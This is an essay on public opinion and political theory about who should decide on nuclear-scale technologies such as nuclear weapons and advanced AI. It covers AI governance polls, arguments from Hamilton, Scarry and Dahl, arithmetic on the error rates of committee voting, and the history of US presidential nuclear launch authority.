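# Public views of who should govern nuclear-scale technologies: a president, a small expert group, or an institution

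## The three kinds of decider and how opinion about them is measured

A nuclear-scale technology is one whose misuse or failure could kill very many people or change the balance of power between states. Nuclear weapons were the first. Many researchers and the heads of several AI companies now compare advanced artificial intelligence to them, which has revived the question, first faced by governments in the 1940s, of who should make decisions about such a technology. The decider could be one elected leader, a small group of experts, or a standing institution with rules and several members. Pollsters have asked the public versions of this question, mostly in the United States, and the answers vary a good deal depending on how they ask.

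### The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many specialists think the comparison is misleading. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that AI's effects are nothing like as sudden or extreme as those of a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the analogy because AI has uses across the whole economy, unlike a warhead, which has only one. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that governments would find AI far harder to contain than nuclear weapons because tens of firms in many countries develop it.

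The fullest survey of the argument is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, in which the political scientist Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also acknowledge that AI is software, that it develops faster, that private companies lead it, that inspectors would struggle to verify any limits on it, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz concludes that the comparison "remains contested" but is useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

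*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, and that is the likeness that matters for the question of who decides. The differences still matter too. One person can have the power to order a missile launch because the state owns every missile, whereas no state owns every AI model, and a model spreads easily once its developer publishes the weights, the file of numbers that makes it run.

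### A leader, a panel, an institution

A single leader is one elected person, usually a president, who can decide alone. An everyday example is a mayor who orders a town to evacuate before a flood. At the extreme, the American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

An expert panel is a small group appointed for its technical knowledge, such as the outside doctors and statisticians who advise a drug regulator on whether a new medicine works. Some panels only advise, while others make the decision themselves, and a respondent who picks "experts" from a pollster's list may have either kind in mind.

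A standing institution is a permanent body with legal powers, procedures and several members, such as a legislature, a regulator or an international agency. A town council that rules on a planning application after a public notice and a vote is a small example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors, is a larger one. American commissions of this type often have five members, allow no more than three from one party, and stagger their terms so that a new president does not replace them all at once.

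In practice, the three kinds of decider overlap. A president appoints a regulator's commissioners and chooses their chair, and the regulator employs its own specialists. Someone who tells a pollster that a federal agency should govern AI may favor the agency for its scientists or its legal powers, or simply because they don't want politicians to decide. Polls about AI usually add a fourth option, the companies that make it.

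### What "govern" covers

The word "govern" mixes together at least five decisions.

| Decision | For nuclear technology | For advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Start a weapons programme | Train a more powerful model |
| Whether to release | Sell a reactor design abroad | Put a model on sale or publish its weights |
| When to use | Order a strike | Let a model take part in a military operation |
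| What safety rules to set | Require locks on warheads and licences for reactors | Require tests and incident reports |
| When to stop | Dismantle warheads or shut a reactor | Pause training or withdraw a model |

Medicine already divides up decisions like these, and few people find it odd. Legislators write the law on drug safety, specialists judge the trial data, and a doctor decides which patient gets the drug. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a polling group at the University of Maryland, used drug regulation as an example when it explained AI regulation to respondents, noting that the US government requires new drugs to pass a series of tests before anyone can market them.

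Americans split the work on AI in a similar way. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults in which 54% said the US government should write the rules and 53% said companies should agree on a shared set; respondents could evidently choose both. For safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts to do the work, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% of them must have wanted the government to write the rules and independent experts to run the tests, because 72 and 54 add up to 126. A single question about who should "govern AI" would not have shown that these people want an institution for one decision and experts for another.

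### How to read a poll

One poll question shows most of the problems that can arise in measuring opinion about who should decide. On 12–15 December 2025, pollsters for Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered American voters whom they "trust most to regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence" in the United States. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. Another 11% chose no regulation, and 1% didn't know.

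Fox gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. For Fox's 1,001 respondents, that maximum is 3.1 points. If the pollsters drew a hundred fresh samples, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin on the gap between two answers to the same question is wider. It is about 4.5 points for the tech industry's 28% and Congress's 24%, so the poll doesn't show which of them voters prefer. The president trails Congress by 13 points, well beyond the margin of under 4 points on that gap.

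Pollsters usually weight answers so that the sample resembles the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a "design effect" of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Margins of error are larger for smaller groups. In a December 2025 poll of 1,146 adults by AP-NORC (2025), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, the margin was 4.0 points for everyone, 6.2 for Republicans, 6.0 for Democrats and 9.1 for independents. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), Fox's write-up of its own poll, reports that men and the over-65s lean towards Congress while women and younger voters lean towards the tech industry, but the evidence for these differences is much weaker than the evidence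 for the national figures.

The margin of error also covers only chance error in sampling. Fox picked names at random from a national voter file. A survey on AI regulation that The Fulcrum reported in 2024 had a margin below 2 points, but its 3,610 registered voters came from a commercial online panel that people had chosen to join. If people who join differ from other voters in ways that weighting misses, a larger sample does not correct the resulting bias.

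Fox's item was a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick one answer from a list. (The Pew Research Center uses the same term for questions that ask for a yes or no on every item.) In May 2026 the same pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters about each body separately. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments. This does not mean the industry's support doubled in five months, because voters could now back several bodies and were asked about responsibility instead of trust. A forced choice better shows which decider people think should win a conflict, while ratings better show which ones they would accept.

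Fox's list of options had no expert panel, regulator or international body, so voters who wanted one of those had to choose something else. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a 2026 report from an American AI-policy group, included independent experts in its ratings, and they came first with 71%, ahead of tech companies (61%) and federal agencies (51%). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, measured the effect of an extra option on a related subject. Support among American voters for banning local data centres fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when they could choose standards instead.

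The order of the options also affects the answers. The Pew Research Center (2019) found that an item's place in a tick-all-that-apply list changed the share of respondents who ticked it by about 3 points on average across 21 of its American surveys, and it reports one shift of 15 points. Fox rotated the order of its four deciders for this reason, but always put "should it not be regulated" last.

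Support for caution and oversight varies with how polls word the question. Two American polls gave voters a choice that mentioned China. Fox News offered "rapid advancement" to keep a lead over China and other nations, or "careful development" to address risks, and 80% chose careful development. Napolitan News (2026), which polled 1,000 registered voters online on 9–10 March, instead tied China to the cautious option, strict regulations "that might allow countries like China" to become the world leader. Only 33% chose the strict regulations, while 43% preferred limited regulation and 23% were not sure. In the AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing.

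Wording can appear to reverse a result. In February and March 2026, 52% of Annenberg's respondents said the federal government rather than the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Different samples may explain part of the difference, but a person can also think a national problem needs a national rule and still distrust the federal officials who would write it.

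It is hard to believe that nearly every American voter has a view about who should regulate AI, though only 1% gave Fox no answer. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June 2026 that let people say they were unsure. When the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% would give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the companies, and 35% were not sure. Among those who chose a side, 75% chose the government. Asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That same month, 68% of US adults told Gallup (2026) that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

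Pollsters disagree about whether to offer an "I don't know" option. Pew's international surveys have typically not offered one, though respondents may skip a question. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a paper on this choice, opens with a message that supports offering the option. An anonymous respondent had lost the "I don't know" button halfway through a questionnaire and wanted the resulting answer treated as "forced and therefore invalid."

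**The office and the person.** "The president" is an office, but most people who hear the words picture whoever holds it. In the December 2025 Fox poll, 44% of voters approved of Donald Trump's performance and 11% trusted the president most to regulate AI. Even if everyone in that 11% approved of Trump, three quarters of those who approved of him preferred another answer, so for most of them approval did not mean wanting the president to decide. It is just as risky to infer from disapproval of a president that people oppose giving the office power. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found in October 2026 that 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that result doesn't show what powers they think his successors should have.

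Questions about "the federal government" have some of the same problem. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 36% of voters had confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 57% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters. The overall figure had barely changed since 2023, despite a change of president, so some voters may have gained confidence while others lost it.

### Two methods that go further

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals. The researcher randomly varies the proposals' features, such as who decides and who can overrule the decision. This randomization lets the researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

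In a briefed survey, respondents read background and opposing arguments before they decide. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), for example, explained two general approaches to regulating AI companies before it asked American voters about specific proposals.

### The missing question

Few surveys offer exactly the choice between a single leader, an expert panel and a standing institution. One of the closest on AI polled computer science professors rather than the public. *Experts favor new U.S. agency to govern AI* (Axios, 2023) reports a summer 2023 survey that asked 213 of them, at leading American universities, who should regulate AI. Of these, 37% chose a federal agency, 22% a global organisation or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. The professors strongly preferred institutions to a president, but the reported answers do not include an expert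 panel, on which they might themselves sit.

Surveys of the American public each cover only part of this question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that adults' top choices to determine the development of very advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. This compares experts with institutions, though an "international scientific organisation" could count as either. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, which span all three types of decider. Working out which decider the public would choose therefore requires combining polls on nuclear weapons, polls on AI, and older questions about general trust in leaders, experts and institutions.

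## Arguments for and against each kind of decider

Arguments about who should hold dangerous powers are much older than nuclear weapons. Plato wanted specially trained rulers, and Americans spent much of 1787 and 1788 arguing over whether power was safer with one person or with several. Nuclear weapons made the question harder because one decision can now kill millions of people within an hour, and nobody can reverse it.

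### The single leader

The classic defence of a single decider is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay from March 1788 that urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed US constitution. Hamilton argues that some dangers, above all foreign attack, call for fast, firm and sometimes secret action. One person can act this way more easily than a group, and each extra member makes it harder. When one person decides, voters also know whom to blame and can remove that person. He concludes that a single elected person should hold executive power, including the conduct of war.

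Hamilton stressed that when several people share a decision, each can avoid blame by claiming that the others overruled him, and the public rarely has the time or the means to find out what happened. His example was New York, where the governor chose officials together with a council. Some of the appointments were scandalous, but the governor and the council blamed each other, and voters never learned who was responsible. Those voters lacked what is now called accountability, which covers a decider's duty to explain a decision and the power of others to punish, remove or overrule the decider.

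Hamilton also denied that a small group is safer than one person. He argued that a clever member can unite a council of six to a dozen, which then has more influence than any individual and attracts less suspicion. In his view, having more people protects the public only when the group is too large to conspire easily. This objection applies much more to a small expert panel than to a legislature with hundreds of members.

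He did not want one person to decide everything, though. He thought speed in a legislature more often does harm than good, because disagreement makes a majority stop and think. The constitution he was defending gave Congress the power to declare war and made the president commander of the forces. So his essay supports sole authority over nuclear weapons only if ordering a strike is part of fighting a war. If the strike starts the war, the decision looks more like one for the legislature.

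*Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2014) sets out the argument of *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, a book by the Harvard professor Elaine Scarry. She argues that the constitution put two checks on war: Congress had to declare it, and ordinary people had to be willing to fight it. Some 250,000 soldiers were unwilling and deserted the Confederate army, which she counts as a big reason why the South lost the Civil War. A nuclear strike needs neither a vote nor a large army. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number, and she concludes that a country that keeps them has in effect gone back to monarchy, however decent its president may be. Her earlier article, *War and the Social Contract*, draws on Kant's principle that the people who bear the burdens of a war should have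 the decisive voice in whether to fight it, because a head of state can pass those burdens on to them.

Scarry (2016), in *Democracy and Nuclear Weapons Cannot Co-Exist*, compared how Congress decided to declare each of its five wars with how President Eisenhower discussed using nuclear weapons over the Taiwan Straits in 1954 and Berlin in 1959. Members of Congress debated in public, as equals, and voted on a specific text. Eisenhower talked with subordinates, none of whom dissented by her account, and the talks ended without a vote or a clear statement of what he would do. The public learned of them about thirty years later.

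A president can also misread a warning, panic, fall ill or be wrong, and under sole authority nobody else has the legal power to say no. Hamilton's remedy was to remove the person at the next election, which would be too late for anyone killed in a nuclear war. Sterre van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) that a war between nuclear-armed states would probably destroy the courts and elections through which survivors could punish whoever started it, and that even without a war, voters know too little to judge a president's nuclear decisions. The US government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document, which is long enough for 14 presidential elections.

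Voters can't solve this problem by choosing carefully beforehand, because a state can deter an attack only if its threat to retaliate is believable. A candidate who would never carry out the threat must therefore sound exactly like one who would, and voters who want the threat but not the war can't tell the two apart. Van Buuren concludes that voting for either candidate is not real consent to nuclear use.

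Defenders of sole authority can argue that a committee would have no time to meet, since a ballistic missile may land minutes after anyone detects it. Van Buuren accepts that time is this short for some retaliation, but not for first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them. The US government estimated in 1985 that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Even retaliation can often wait, since submarines at sea should survive an attack and could fire days or weeks later. India plans for a delayed response. *Bomb Control*, a 2015 review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that if the United States took its vulnerable land-based missiles off high alert, a president would have hours or days to consult others and could still rely on the submarines.

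Speed remains a problem in one case, an attack on the capital that could kill everyone with the legal power to order retaliation. A government can give military officers that power in advance, but then unelected people make the decision. If it insists on an elected person, that person has to act too fast for anyone else to take part. A country faces this dilemma only if it thinks its retaliation must be nearly certain, and some strategists think a reasonable chance is enough to deter an enemy.

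The review in Issues in Science and Technology also argues against Scarry that Congress itself delegated the power to react in an emergency, that presidents have informally consulted congressional leaders when there was time, and that the Roman Republic, which was not a monarchy, appointed dictators in a crisis. Hamilton had used the same Roman example. Paul Kahn argues in *Democracy Won't Help* that no court can order Congress to do its duty or make citizens deliberate, so giving a decision back to Congress achieves little if its members don't want it. Scarry answers that Congress became feeble because it lost its responsibility for war, and would recover if it got that responsibility back. That may be right, but it is untested, because Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons.

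The argument from speed is weak for most decisions about advanced AI. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and its developer chooses the release date. But withdrawing a dangerous model could be urgent, and so could some military uses. Hamilton's argument about blame applies more widely, because voters cannot remove the head of a company. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this point against AI developers in 2026.

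### The expert panel

Supporters of expert control argue that specialists should decide because decisions about warheads, reactors or advanced AI require technical knowledge that specialists have and most citizens and politicians lack, and a mistake could kill very many people. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied to this argument in the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship was his name for rule by a minority with supposedly special qualifications. He presented the argument in a shorter form in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile the same year.

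He chose nuclear weapons because they give his opponents about their strongest case. Few policies are as complex, and none could harm more people. He also refused to dismiss guardianship merely because tyrants have used it as an excuse, since democratic ideas would also look bad if judged by their misuse. He argued that a true guardian needs moral understanding, technical knowledge, and what he called virtue, the will to pursue the public good instead of private advantage.

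Dahl listed five moral questions that no physicist or general can settle by calculation: whether nuclear war could ever be justified, whether it is acceptable to threaten nuclear war in order to prevent one, when (if ever) to use the weapons, which targets to allow, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He drew on a 1983 letter in which the American Catholic bishops rejected any deliberate start to a nuclear war, however limited, and any attack on enemy cities in revenge for attacks on American ones. A specialist can estimate how many people a strike on Moscow's command centres would kill, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should order it. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few officials who made nuclear policy had better moral judgement than other people, and he suspected that their training might even weaken it. The scientists who advised the US government in 1949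 against building the hydrogen bomb gave moral reasons as well as technical ones, so even a technical panel may find the two hard to separate.

Experts have trouble with the technical side too. To know a great deal about one thing, a person usually has to neglect others, and no single science covers everything that a policy involves. Dahl suggests testing anyone who claims otherwise by having them propose policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each field mark the results. Technical advice also depends on hunches about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several warheads, each with its own target, on a single missile, critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead. Dahl also cites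 a 1980 review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that experts predicted little better than anyone else. That evidence is fair but limited, because forecasting is a hard test and an engineer who can't predict Soviet policy may still know which reactor valve will fail.

Dahl thought the part of the argument about risk was new. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. The government can choose a programme that would certainly save 200 of them, or one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. But when the psychologists described the same programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of none and a two-in-three chance of 600), most people chose the gamble.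 Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

Nuclear strategy poses the same kind of problem, with far larger numbers and no reliable probabilities. Dahl imagines two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second. The expected loss is then about 5% of the population under either strategy. An expert could, at best, supply the percentages. Choosing between the strategies means deciding how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one, and no one is an expert on that question.

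Supporters of expert panels can reasonably reply that if nobody has special moral judgement, experts are no worse than a president or a voter on moral questions and better on technical ones, so they should do better overall. Dahl answers that the public does not lend power to guardians in the full sense and can take it back only by revolution. He adds that no country has found a reliable way to choose and train virtuous guardians or remove bad ones. He thought the record of twentieth-century regimes that claimed to know the common good was enough evidence of this.

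The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if experts would decide better, it does not follow that they have a right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to make him eat it. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In his view, political power needs a justification that people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks could accept, and they would not agree on who the experts are. This objection doesn't tell us how much extra risk of catastrophe a society should accept in order to respect it. Someone who thinks an expert panel would save millions of lives may decide that the lives matter more.

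Dahl adds that people learn from their own mistakes, so a democracy that errs can improve and its citizens can grow more responsible. This argument fits nuclear weapons badly, though it is persuasive about taxes or schools, because a nuclear mistake may leave nobody alive to learn from it. He is more convincing here when he argues that a flawed democracy is a misfortune for its people but a flawed dictatorship is far worse, and that even a perfect guardianship would deny most people any share in making the laws they live under.

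These arguments count against experts who rule, but much less against experts who advise or who decide within limits that elected people have set and can change. Dahl accepted this when he said that technocrats should be governed rather than made into governors. In *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, an early review of Dahl's book, Schaefer (1986) argued that citizens may have to leave some decisions to people who are better informed, but that they become political children if they also credit those people with a superior ability to make moral choices.

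### What citizens need to know before they delegate

Delegating safely takes some knowledge too. *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* (Foreign Policy In Focus) quotes passages from Dahl's book in which he distinguishes delegating authority from "alienating" it. People delegate when they understand a subject well enough to set the terms on which an expert decides. If they don't understand even that much, they have lost control, even if they still hold it under the constitution. Dahl believed this had already happened with nuclear weapons. His worry was long-standing, and Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which he called it scarcely debatable that democracy did not work effectively on atomic energy policy.

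In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) proposed a remedy, again drawing on the 1985 book. Any citizen could use interactive television to look up a public issue and read, watch or listen to an account at a suitable level of difficulty. Commissions of scholars would prepare the accounts, setting out the alternatives, their likely results and how far to trust the estimates. Professional associations and learned societies, not the government, would appoint the scholars. If enough citizens complained that something was missing, a commission would have to address it.

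He also proposed a "minipopulus", a group of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would spend a year on one issue with help from scholars and staff. Peixoto traces the idea to Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970). The members would then rank the main policy options. Their ranking would have no legal force, but it would show what the wider public might want if it knew as much as they did, and officials who disagreed would have to explain why. A briefed survey has a similar aim, but its participants read for only about an hour.

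Dahl admitted he was worried that the scholars' commissions might return power to the guardians while appearing democratic. He relied on the number and independence of the associations to prevent that. The writer at Foreign Policy In Focus considered the proposals mere tweaks and wanted to abolish the weapons instead. Secrecy is a harder problem. Kennette Benedict, a former editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that citizens need authoritative public information about nuclear weapons and military plans. But no commission could publish most of those plans. A minipopulus could sensibly discuss whether to build a new missile or what tests an AI model should pass before release, but it would find it much harder to discuss when to fire the missile.

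### The standing institution

Supporters of an institution argue that a permanent body should make decisions about a nuclear-scale technology, or at least have the power to block them. Such a technology outlasts the people who first make decisions about it. Warheads stay in service for decades, while an American president normally serves four or eight years. A permanent body keeps its records and much of its staff when leaders change. If it has to publish its reasons, outsiders can find errors in them, and if it has several members, they can catch each other's mistakes. Scarry admired declarations of war for their public debate among equals and recorded vote, which are also reasons to trust an institution.

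How much it helps to have several members depends on the voting rule and on how differently the members think. Any decider can err by allowing something it should have stopped (wrongful approval) or by stopping something it should have allowed (wrongful refusal). Suppose each person wrongly approves 2% of dangerous proposals and wrongly refuses 5% of safe ones. These figures are made up, but the arithmetic would work the same way with others.

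| Who decides | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2% | 5% |
| Two people, and both must approve | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Two people, and either can approve | 3.96% | 0.25% |
| A majority of three | about 0.12% | about 0.73% |
| A majority of three who share one judgement half the time | about 1.06% | about 2.86% |

If each person independently has a 2% chance of approving a dangerous proposal and a 5% chance of refusing a safe one, requiring two people to approve lowers the chance of wrongful approval to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, but raises the chance of wrongful refusal to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A majority vote among three people makes both errors less likely than one person deciding alone, because at least two must err. The chance of wrongful approval is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, and the same formula with 5% in place of 2% gives 0.73% for wrongful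 refusal.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of approving projects. In what they called a hierarchy, every level must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any one of several deciders can approve it. Hierarchies let through fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. Which does better depends on how many proposals are bad and how much harm each kind of error does.

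By the table's rough estimates, out of 10,000 dangerous proposals and 10,000 safe ones, a majority of three wrongly approves about 12 of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses about 73 of the safe ones. If two people must agree, they wrongly approve only 4 but wrongly refuse 975. The stricter rule therefore prevents about 8 wrongful approvals but adds about 900 wrongful refusals. That rule is worth having if one wrongful approval does more harm than about 115 wrongful refusals. A nuclear first strike easily meets that condition. Approving an AI model that might help doctors find new drugs may not, and people who disagree about regulating AI often disagree about how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal.

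Letting several companies each release a powerful model without anyone's permission is like the rule that either person can approve. If ten companies each have a 2% chance of wrongly releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The public would be much less safe than with the single decider in the table, even if each company were as careful as that decider.

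The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, explains why majority voting works well here. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. For example, three people who are each right only 40% of the time will be right about 35% of the time by majority vote.

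The assumption that the three members judge independently is doubtful. In the last row of the table, they share one judgement in half of all cases, perhaps because they rely on the same briefing, and judge separately in the other half. Wrongful approvals rise to 1.06%, about nine times the rate for three independent people. About 94% of these errors come from the cases in which the members share one judgement, so adding members would hardly help. Even a thousand members would leave the rate at 1% if they all shared one judgement half the time. Choosing members who think differently would therefore help more than adding members who trained together and read the same intelligence report.

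### Delay, capture and distance from voters

The table does not account for how long each decider takes. Three people take longer to decide than one, and if the danger arrives before they vote, the result is the same as if they had refused. Critics of institutions emphasize delay, and they have a point about retaliation against incoming missiles. For most other decisions, Hamilton's remark about legislatures applies, and a slower decision may well be better.

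A common compromise is to let one person act in an emergency and have the institution review the act later. This works only if the institution can reverse what the person did. It can restart a reactor or put a model back on sale, but it can't undo a missile strike. So it makes sense to let almost anyone order a stop and to require several people to approve a launch or a release. In the table these are the same rule, because if either of two people can stop something, both have to approve it.

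The second familiar complaint is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule may be worth a fortune to a few firms and cost each member of the public very little, so the firms put much more effort into influencing it. The regulator also depends on the firms for information, and its staff may hope to work for them. The danger seems especially serious for advanced AI, because developers know more about their own models than any government does. In the error example, capture would make members more likely to approve dangerous proposals and to make the same mistake together.

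The staggered terms and party limits of American commissions do little to protect them from an industry that courts both parties. Publishing the reasons for decisions helps more, if outsiders have enough information to check them. Expert panels run the same risk, since people who know an industry well have often worked in it. Dahl's plan to have many separate associations choose the scholars could reduce this risk, because a company would have to win over many of them. The table treats how often members err and how much they think alike as given, though both depend partly on who appoints them.

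The table also oversimplifies by treating every proposal as plainly dangerous or plainly safe, as Dahl's two strategies show. Two commissioners can agree on every probability and still vote differently because one minds a small chance of total destruction much more than the other does. Neither has made an error that a third member could catch. The vote then decides whose values to follow, and it is fair to ask why those commissioners' values should count more than everyone else's.

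Voters can dismiss a president, but they can't directly dismiss a commissioner, and most could not name one. If a commission makes a terrible decision, its members can blame each other, as New York's governor and council did. Voters have even less control over an international agency. But van Buuren points out that nuclear war would affect everyone on earth, while only the citizens of nine nuclear-armed states could have even a theoretical say in starting one. By that standard, an American president and an American commission both represent too few people. An international body could represent more of the people at risk, but each of them would have less influence.

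Institutions usually try to reduce their distance from the public by publishing their reasons, which suits some decisions better than others. A government that announced exactly when it would and would not use nuclear weapons would weaken its threats, so a nuclear institution would have to keep part of its reasoning secret. An AI regulator could publish more, though it would still need to protect trade secrets and the details of dangerous capabilities. Publishing the standard a model must meet would also help developers build to it.

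## What happened when each kind of decider held nuclear decisions

Since 1945, presidents, panels of scientists and permanent bodies have all had some say over nuclear technology, and the American cases are the best documented. One case is enough to show that something is possible, such as a president overruling a panel or a government turning inspectors away, but there are too few cases to show which kind of decider is best. Presidents handled war and commissions handled reactors, so their records may differ because they faced different decisions. No one can know what would have happened if Harry Truman had taken his scientists' advice in January 1950.

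### How the president came to hold the decision

When Truman became president in April 1945, he did not know that the United States was building an atomic bomb. By the time General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him on 25 April, planners already assumed that the air force would use the bomb against Japan. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists history of launch authority, concludes that Truman had little to do with the order to use it. Groves drafted the order in July, and the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it. Under it, the air force was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities when the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. Truman could have stopped this but didn't, and Groves later called the president's role "one of noninterference."

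That changed on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." Japan had just offered to surrender, which probably influenced the timing. But Truman also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on the armed forces, which had been free to continue the bombing unless the president intervened and now needed his approval.

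In 1946 Congress gave custody of US nuclear weapons to a civilian commission and let the president decide when to transfer them to the military. Truman refused to do so in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so anyone who had one could have set it off.

Two months later the National Security Council, a committee of the president's senior foreign and defence officials, adopted a paper called NSC-30. It left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required." Most of the paper argues against deciding anything else in advance, because nobody could foresee the circumstances of a war and the Soviet Union must never suspect the United States of hesitating. NSC-30 also warns that an early debate would put a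 moral question to the American people before the question's importance for security was clear. If the people were to decide at all, it argues, they should do so during an actual emergency.

In his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (1948), the State Department official George Allen warned of another kind of public pressure. He thought the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because people would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could prevent. Not everyone in government assumed that the president would decide alone. According to notes reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, one official placed the decision with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services).

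Britain briefly had a say too. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, but the American law of 1946 ended that arrangement. When Truman said in November 1950 that he was actively considering nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman stated only that he hoped to keep Attlee informed. Later presidents promised to consult allies if time or circumstances allowed, but Knight-Boyle finds that none accepted a binding limit.

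The president kept sole authority over nuclear weapons, but the reason for it changed as Soviet missiles made a surprise attack possible. Truman had wanted to keep generals from using the weapons hastily. By the 1960s, planners wanted a president who could order retaliation within minutes. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make the decision, but that "history had given him this power."

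### How an order reaches the crews today

If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers alert the president. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Detecting and assessing the attack and launching a response would use up part of that time, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. A president who wants to strike first can call the officers instead, and may then have no deadline.

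The steps after that are much the same in both cases:

1. The president holds a conference with whichever senior advisers are available, usually including the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They can object, but the president doesn't need their agreement.
2. The president chooses from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football". If there is time, planners can draw up a new option.
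3. The president reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove his identity to a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon.
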